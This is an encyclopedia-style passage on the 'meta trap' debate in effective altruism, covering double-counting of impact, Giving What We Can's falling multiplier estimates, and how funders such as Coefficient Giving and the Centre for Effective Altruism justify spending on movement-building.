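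Shah suggested that an independent "Meta Charity Evaluators" might do this, similar to Animal Charity Evaluators, which estimates the cost-effectiveness of each activity at the charities it reviews. He wasn't sure it was worth creating for so few organisations with so little money.

### Todd's request for proof

Todd also commented on Shah's post. He said 80,000 Hours had already discussed some of the concerns, and asked for a detailed case that they were actual problems, not just possible ones. Shah answered with two examples.

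Giving What We Can's estimate of the value of a pledge was more speculative. Shah noted that it assumed a constant drop-out rate, whereas he guessed that the rate would rise for about ten years and then fall. The organisation also relied on members to report what they would have given anyway. Shah wrote that every pledge from the student group at Berkeley would have happened as long as some sort of pledge existed, but he guessed that some members had credited Giving What We Can with causing theirs. Local groups then applied its figure of $73,000 per pledge to their own members, who might well drop out more often. Some students also told the Berkeley group they would take the pledge but never did.

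Shah's more concrete example was an effort to start new local groups. Its evaluators estimated that each hour of staff time produced between $187 and $1,270. They left out the time of the people who ran the new groups, which Shah put at about 20 hours per group. Including it reduced the range to about $167–890. He also thought even the pessimistic estimate assumed too many groups would survive, and concluded that the work was probably worth about $200 an hour. At that value, the effort seemed barely worthwhile if Giving What We Can had also overvalued its pledges. He still thought the effort had been worth making, because the calculation left out other benefits.

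A commenter from 80,000 Hours replied that volunteers might give up very little of value, since much of their time seemed to come out of other leisure activities. Someone who had led the Berkeley group for about ten hours a week disagreed, saying they would probably have taken another class, found a paid teaching job or done research. The first commenter explained that they had been thinking of other extracurricular activities, such as a chess society, and accepted that giving up a research project could be a significant loss.

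The commenter from 80,000 Hours also argued that organisations could be claiming too little credit. Suppose Bob is 80% likely to take the pledge, an 80,000 Hours careers workshop raises this to 90%, and a talk by Giving What We Can raises it to 100%. Giving What We Can gets credit for the last ten points and 80,000 Hours gets none, even though Bob would not have signed without the workshop. Shah thought the example depended on the steps being small. If a local group raises someone's chance to 30% and an 80,000 Hours workshop then persuades them to sign on the spot, 80,000 Hours counts the whole pledge and the group probably counts a good part of it too.

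Neither could settle the matter by argument. As Shah said, proving double-counting would require comparing records from local groups, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and he had none of those records. In his 2021 review, he wrote that the biggest criticism of his post was that it had not shown that any of the traps had happened.

### Giving What We Can's multipliers since 2015

Giving What We Can later provided some of the missing evidence. In an appeal for its 2016 budget, it estimated that each dollar it spent would move around $103 to top charities, after adjusting for what people would have given anyway. Shah quoted a ratio of 104:1, or 6:1 on pessimistic assumptions. Giving What We Can's estimates have since fallen substantially.

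| Period | Best-guess multiplier | Value per new pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures Shah quoted in 2016 | 104 | $73,000 |
| 2020–2022 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 2023–2024 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | $15,000 |

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, the source of the latest figures, estimates that the organisation produced $16 million for highly effective charities at a cost of $2.3 million. The organisation expects a new member to give about $100,000 over a lifetime and counts $15,000 of this as its own effect.

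Aidan Whitfield, who works at Giving What We Can, explained why its multiplier fell from 30 in the previous evaluation to 6. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) reported that yearly costs were about two and a half times as high as in 2020–2022, while the number of new pledges per year was about 40% lower. With the old costs, the multiplier would have been about 17. The rest of the fall came largely from stricter methods, so the earlier figure of 30 was probably too high.

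Among other errors, the earlier evaluation misjudged drop-out. It found that the average member's recorded donations stayed level or rose over time. With more data, Whitfield found that 59% of members recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30% did so after five years. Shah was right that the drop-out rate was not constant, but wrong about how it changed over time, because the steepest losses come at the start. Whitfield modelled the share of members who record donations *t* years after pledging as 28% + 31% × 0.52^*t*, which falls quickly and then levels off at 28%.

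The 28% of members who record donations give about $8,500 a year, and the model assumes they continue for 35 years, so the average pledge produces about ten years' worth of recorded giving. Whitfield had only ten years of data, and just over half of the pledge's value, after discounting, comes from later years. If the share of members who record donations keeps shrinking, pledges are worth considerably less. The 2025 evaluation found that members were dropping out faster than previously estimated, but that those who stayed gave more over time.

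Members don't have to record their donations, so some of the missing 70% may still be giving. Whitfield used surveys to correct for this and added 14% to the recorded total. A small follow-up survey found little sign that most of the people who recorded nothing were donating to effective charities.

Whitfield also used surveys to estimate how much members would have given without Giving What We Can, and concluded that it had caused 33% of their donations. For the largest donors included, the figure was only 14%. He left out everyone who gave more than $1 million a year, because the two who answered said the organisation had made no difference. For people who did not reply, he assumed half the effect reported by those who did, and acknowledged that he had no strong reason for that figure. As in 2016, the estimates rely on members' own reports of what they would have given otherwise, but they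 are now heavily discounted.

In his pessimistic estimate, Whitfield discounted future donations more heavily, which lowered the value of a pledge by 16%, and dropped the allowance for unrecorded gifts. He also counted 50% of donations as effective, down from his best guess of 77%, and credited Giving What We Can with causing 26% of them, down from 33%. Each change lowers the value of a pledge by about a third at most, but because the changes multiply, together they reduce it from $15,400 to $5,800. Combined with a higher estimate of what staff could have earned and donated elsewhere, they lower the multiplier from 6 to 0.9.

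Whitfield thought it very unlikely that every cautious assumption would be right at once. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but Shah argued that they might share a cause. However, the best guess already includes several cautious choices, such as excluding the largest donors. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, an outside recalculation, used three other models of future donations and got multipliers between 8.3 and 9.2. It also valued pledges only by what new members were expected to give, whereas Whitfield gave half the weight to donations made during the period. It kept his counterfactual estimates, so it does not test them.

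Whitfield deliberately leaves some double-counting in place. If a donor would have given nothing had either GiveWell or Giving What We Can been missing, he counts the whole donation for Giving What We Can. He argues that, because GiveWell already exists, Giving What We Can's incentive to work with that donor should reflect the full amount. It would therefore claim the entire $2,000 in the version of Alice's story where she needs all five organisations. Whitfield does divide credit between recruiting a member and keeping one. He advises Giving What We Can and its partners to count $10,000 for obtaining a pledge, and leaves the other $5,000 for supporting the member later.

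All these multipliers are averages. After Whitfield (2026) posted *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* on the Forum, Vasco Grilo argued in the comments that the multiplier on the last dollar spent should be close to one, since if it were higher, spending more would do more good. Whitfield replied that GWWC aims for a multiplier of five even on its marginal growth activities, such as booths at conferences. One reason is that the estimate treats all effective charities as equally good, so the multiplier is lower for anyone who values some of them much more than others. It would fall from five to one for a donor who sees value in only a fifth of the money raised.

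Comparing one period with another gives only a rough idea of the marginal return. From 2023–2024 to 2025, estimated value rose by about $4 million a year while costs rose by about $340,000, which would be a return of roughly 12:1. But from 2020–2022 to 2023–2024, costs rose by more than $1 million a year and the estimated value of pledges halved. Changes in method and in the growth of the wider movement affect both comparisons, and recruitment work can take more than a year to produce results.

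### Time, learning and skills

In 2021 Shah thought his clearest criticism of meta-work in practice was that organisations didn't count the resources other people contributed, and that this criticism had become stronger since 2016. By 2021, people running projects to bring newcomers into his field often asked him for an hour or two of his time, and he doubted that they included it in their calculations.

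A commenter on the original post added two further traps, both concerning what a movement gives up when its members do meta-work. The first is that they may learn less, since people who work directly on a problem may get better feedback, meet others who know the subject and develop expertise in it. The second is that the most valuable skills and contacts may be specific to one cause. A graduate degree or a professional network can take years to acquire and may require direct work. Another commenter compared the movement to a company running a big marketing campaign while still developing its product.

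Whitfield's evaluation counts staff time at Giving What We Can as a cost, but only in money. He assumes that the staff could have earned twice as much elsewhere and donated half of it. Outside readers told him that this was too harsh on the organisation, and it may overestimate the lost donations. But it leaves out what someone would have learned in five years of malaria research. The commenter who raised these traps left open whether a movement learns faster by training its own members or by recruiting people who already have the knowledge. If recruiting is faster, the movement could regain some of the lost expertise that way.

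## How the argument has been used in decisions on funding EA infrastructure

Effective altruists have continued to make Hurford's argument in disputes over EA infrastructure (the groups, events, websites and support organisations that serve the movement), but they rarely use the phrase "meta trap". The main funders of this work don't use the phrase either when they explain their spending, and there is no public evidence that Hurford's post changed a particular grant.

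### The multiplier a one-cause donor needs

One post on the EA Forum argued that movement-building was short of money, and suggested that a donor could help several causes at once by giving to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA groups and projects. A commenter who worked on movement-building full-time broadly agreed, but thought many donors preferred one cause far more strongly than the post allowed for. Some believe that a dollar to the Long-Term Future Fund, which tries to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, does 100 times as much good as a dollar to the fund for global development. The commenter guessed that movement-building would need a multiplier of about 4 or 5 to beat a direct gift from such a donor, but said they had not worked out the maths.

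The missing quantity is the share of the new money that reaches the donor's preferred fund. If that share is *s* and the rest goes to the other fund, each new dollar is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)/100 of a direct gift, so the multiplier must be at least the inverse. A threshold of 4 to 5 implies a share of roughly 19–24%. In the post's example, a donor valued the two causes at 10 and 4 units of good per dollar. If a fifth of the new money went to the better cause, the average new dollar would do 5.2 units of good, and a multiplier of about 1.9 would be enough.

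The post's author replied that this might be a coordination problem. Suppose five donors each care about a different cause, and each dollar spent on movement-building raises $3, split evenly among the five causes. Each donor's dollar brings only 60 cents to their own cause, so each does better by giving directly. But if all five give a dollar to movement-building, it raises $15 and every cause gets $3. A funder that supports all five causes can pay for movement-building without having to coordinate with other donors. This may help explain why so much of the money for EA infrastructure comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks.

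The commenter also gave an example of Hurford's point that direct work can attract people. After winning a large sum in front of an audience, the commenter announced a gift to GiveWell, expecting that a donation to promote something called effective altruism would only confuse people.

### Asking where the chain ends

*Meta-EA Needs Models*, a blog essay written largely as a dialogue, asks, as Hurford did, how movement-building ends in actions that concretely make the world better, though it doesn't mention the meta trap. The essay complains that community-builders can't say whether they are trying to bring in people who would never have joined otherwise or to speed up people who would have joined anyway. Each success of the first kind is worth a career, while the second kind is worth 10 to 50 times less. For example, starting a 40-year career a year earlier adds a fortieth of what recruiting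 the person outright would.

A reader who doubts GiveWell's verdict on a charity can check the inputs to its model one by one. The Meta Trap argues that with community-building, people skip the model and guess directly that one project has 12 units of goodness and another has 10. A funder choosing between two projects needs to know which goal each one serves, because the answer can change a project's value tenfold. The Meta Trap also considers the defence that community-builders have many possible goals, that any fixed agenda would be out of date within a week, and that they do better to take whatever locally useful step they can see. That is a reasonable defence of a movement without a master plan, but it doesn't help a funder compare two projects.

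In 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz applied the argument to grants he had helped to choose for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He thought people should be deeply suspicious when the best way to do good seems to be giving money or power to people like them, and only somewhat less so when it seems to be building a community of such people. He feared that if EA funds mostly gave to other EA funds that existed to expand EA, the result would be "a giant circle of nothing", similar to Club Club but with grants. His best case for this kind of spending was the organisation now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had shown it was getting real access to people in power. He still thought the fund had paid too much. He did not use Hurford's phrase "meta trap", but when a Forum user later tried to find the half-remembered essay, someone suggested searching for that phrase.

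In their first grant round, Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who support meta-charities, faulted some applicants for plans that seemed too complex or involved too many programmes, and others for overstating how well the work would go. This is similar to Hurford's proposal to scrutinise long chains more heavily. However, a plan with many programmes may be broad rather than long, in which case Shah's point about breadth counts in its favour.

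### A rule for the ratio

In a Forum debate about whether community-building could do more harm than good, one commenter asked for a rule of thumb on how much to spend on meta-work relative to direct work. The post under discussion claimed that social movements overvalue gaining power and undervalue achieving their goals. The commenter, who still put a very high expected value on community-building, suspected that most movements fail because they care too little about power. Someone else defended the post's claim by citing Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy, which holds that people devoted to an organisation itself always take control from those devoted to its goals, but knew of no studies to support it.

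Anyone setting such a rule would first have to decide what to count. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). That was 7% more than in 2024, but nearly all the increase came from taking over EA Funds and an office in Oxford. Besceli (2025), in *Marginal funding at EAIF*, expected the EA Infrastructure Fund to make $2.8 million in grants in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. In 2024, 26% of the fund's money went to EA groups and 18% to research, some of which Hurford might have called direct work.

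Coefficient Giving spends far more. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team. The team tries to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes, and now concentrates on AI. It funds the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and university groups, but also programmes that train AI safety researchers. A separate team raises money for global health charities and helps people into useful careers. That team has made over $30 million in grants since 2022, according to Coefficient's *Going Bigger* (2026).

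| Spender | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2025 | $21.8m | Operating costs, including those of EA Funds from July, but not EA Funds' grants |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2025 (forecast) | $2.8m | Grants to groups, services, content and research |
| Coefficient, capacity-building team | 2025 | over $150m | Grants, mostly concerned with AI |
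| Coefficient, Effective Giving & Careers | 2022 to March 2026 | over $30m | Grants to fundraisers, careers programmes, charity incubators and research |

Adding up the figures in the table would count some money twice, because Coefficient's grants pay part of the Centre's costs. The totals also don't show how much goes to effective altruism itself. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives a single total of over $400 million for a fund that supports the EA movement, academic research and career changes.

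Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so its capacity-building team accounted for about 15%. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports a further $418 million in grants for 2025, an unknown part of which came from Coefficient. Including GiveWell's grants would lower the team's share to between 11% and 15%. On the same basis, the Centre and the EA Infrastructure Fund together account for only about 2%, though this leaves out other meta-charities such as 80,000 Hours. The 11–15% share is within the 10–20% that Todd thought best, while the 2% share is well below the 5% he gave as an upper limit for 2015.

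A fixed ratio would also require a funder to spend more on meta-work whenever its direct giving rose, even if the opportunities for recruitment had not changed. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. If its other giving stayed at the 2025 level, the additional $825 million would cut capacity-building's share of its giving from about 15% to 8%. Coefficient would have to spend nearly $150 million more on capacity-building to keep the share at 15%. A ceiling on the share would avoid this problem and could still prompt a review if meta-work outgrew direct work.

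Coefficient usually tries to move money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each, which is closer to what one of Todd's commenters recommended.

### The evidence funders offer

Coefficient Giving has its best numbers for fundraising. The giving organisations it supports moved about $300 million in 2025, and it estimates an average return of five to six dollars per dollar spent. For ten organisations it chose through its first open call, it reports a return of about five dollars per dollar after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway.

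Returns of this size meet the 4–5 threshold only for a donor who values the causes that receive the money, mostly global health. A donor who thinks work on catastrophic risks is 100 times better than those causes would get about 6 cents' worth of direct giving from each dollar. Coefficient also accepts that the next dollar may return less than earlier ones, and asks whether it favours fundraising over careers work because fundraising is easier to measure.

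Coefficient Giving's careers grants suggest that good meta-projects were less scarce than it had believed. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes an open call that drew 474 applications, when staff had put the chance of getting more than 40 at 25%. They awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations, having planned to spend about $5 million. Many of the strongest proposals came from outside the EA network, which makes it less likely that the money will just circulate within the movement. Coefficient used a model to predict about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, which can't be compared with the fundraising multiplier because that counts donations. It calls the estimate early and uncertain, and found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results.

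The capacity-building team has a much larger budget. Its case for that spending, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, begins with an argument very like Wage's, that someone who gets an equally talented friend to spend a career on direct work nearly doubles their own impact. This depends on how easy such friends are to persuade. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were doing useful work on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

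The team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents may have been more likely to name its grantees because they knew who was asking. The survey also mainly covers influences from 2020 to 2022. It is harder still to use the survey to assess the meta trap, because respondents included staff of capacity-building organisations, so a recruiter inspired by another recruiter would count as a success.

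The article also tells the stories of nine people, whom its author admits to partly cherry-picking. Four do or lead technical safety research, two are grantmakers at Coefficient, and the other three have worked in outreach, training or events. That is enough direct work to rule out Club Club, but much of the recruitment has produced more meta-work. The stories also show the wide range of impact that *Meta-EA Needs Models* raised as a concern. One of the grantmakers thinks they became interested in AI safety perhaps six months sooner because they knew people at Oxford who already cared about it. The head of Apollo Research says that his organisation would not exist without MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

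The author admits to having no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work, but still thinks many recent hires at safety research organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building ones. *Now what*, a post for newcomers to AI safety, calls the doubling argument the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument". It accepts that bringing in more people is valuable, but warns that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do direct work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agrees with Coefficient that the field needs more capacity-building, but wants people who do direct work to do more of it alongside their research, which would avoid taking them out of research altogether.

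MATS is the funders' best example of an infrastructure grant that led to direct work. Coefficient Giving first funded MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when some students were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. These results are impressive, but a funder choosing an example from ten years of grants will naturally choose one that grew.

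A recruitment programme can also multiply harm. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader argued that earlier recruitment of people worried about AI had loosely led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that capacity-building has probably done more harm than good if those companies are counted. The article's author replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for speeding up AI should also credit it with the movement to prevent AI catastrophes, without which the world would face the same risks less prepared. This objection differs from Hurford's because it accepts that recruitment leads to direct work and disputes whether that work helps.

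### Growth and approval as measures of success

The Centre for Effective Altruism justifies its spending mainly by growth. In 2025 the number of people using its programmes rose by 20–25% at each level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%, while like-for-like spending rose by 0.4%. The Centre infers that its cost-effectiveness improved substantially, but says it needs better evaluation to measure the improvement and what an extra dollar achieves.

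The Centre gives only one estimate of its impact in dollars, and it is small. People at EA conferences in 2025 signed Giving What We Can pledges worth an estimated $2.6 million, about 12% of the Centre's operating costs, and the Centre has not yet worked out how much of this it caused. Most of its case therefore depends on careers and on donations outside the pledges.

It gives two reasons for wanting growth: people who apply EA principles do good through their jobs and donations, and a growing movement shows outsiders that EA is worth listening to and investing in. A former manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund disputes both reasons in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026). In response to the second, the former manager hopes people listen to EA because it has true and valuable things to say. The essay does not mention the meta trap, but Club Club could also have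 used its growth to justify more growth.

Its criticism of the first reason creates a problem for anyone trying to avoid the trap. From 2018 to 2021 the author ran the Centre's grants to local groups, and judged them mainly by whether members had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers often gave members careers advice, so their funding could depend on what those members chose. The author now thinks this was a mistake, because it encouraged organisers to steer people towards careers the funder already approved of. But a funder worried about Club Club has good reason to ask how many members end up doing direct work. The funder could find out through an independent survey of former members across many groups, without making an organiser's salary depend on a single student's decision.

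Popularity within the movement is a poor substitute for such evidence. Someone who works on the EA Forum uses the phrase "entertainment for EAs" for projects that get enthusiastic feedback from effective altruists but may do little for anyone else. That feedback comes from friends and colleagues in the community, not from the intended beneficiaries. Funders should therefore question results like the satisfaction score for the largest EA Global so far, which was the highest in four years. Commenters replied that people need some enjoyment to join a movement and stay in it, and one suggested applying this suspicion only to large sums.

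Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for EA and AI safety software, welcomed the decision to charge for EA Global tickets because it gave some measure of the event's value. Attendees' willingness to pay shows that they want the event, but not that it leads to direct help, since people also pay for entertainment.

Chen spoke in mid-2026 with Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong, who has advised perhaps two dozen people against starting incubators. His usual reason is that they have never produced anything valuable themselves in the field where they want to launch projects. He made a tentative exception for Chen. When undergraduates hope to help direct the coming wave of donations, Chen tells them to start their own projects, because people, ideas and organisations to fund are scarce when money is plentiful.

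This advice resembles Hurford's call for a stake in direct work, but it concerns a person's record rather than how they divide their donations. It would probably have counted against the students who started MATS. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks any rule of thumb that discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days has proved badly wrong.
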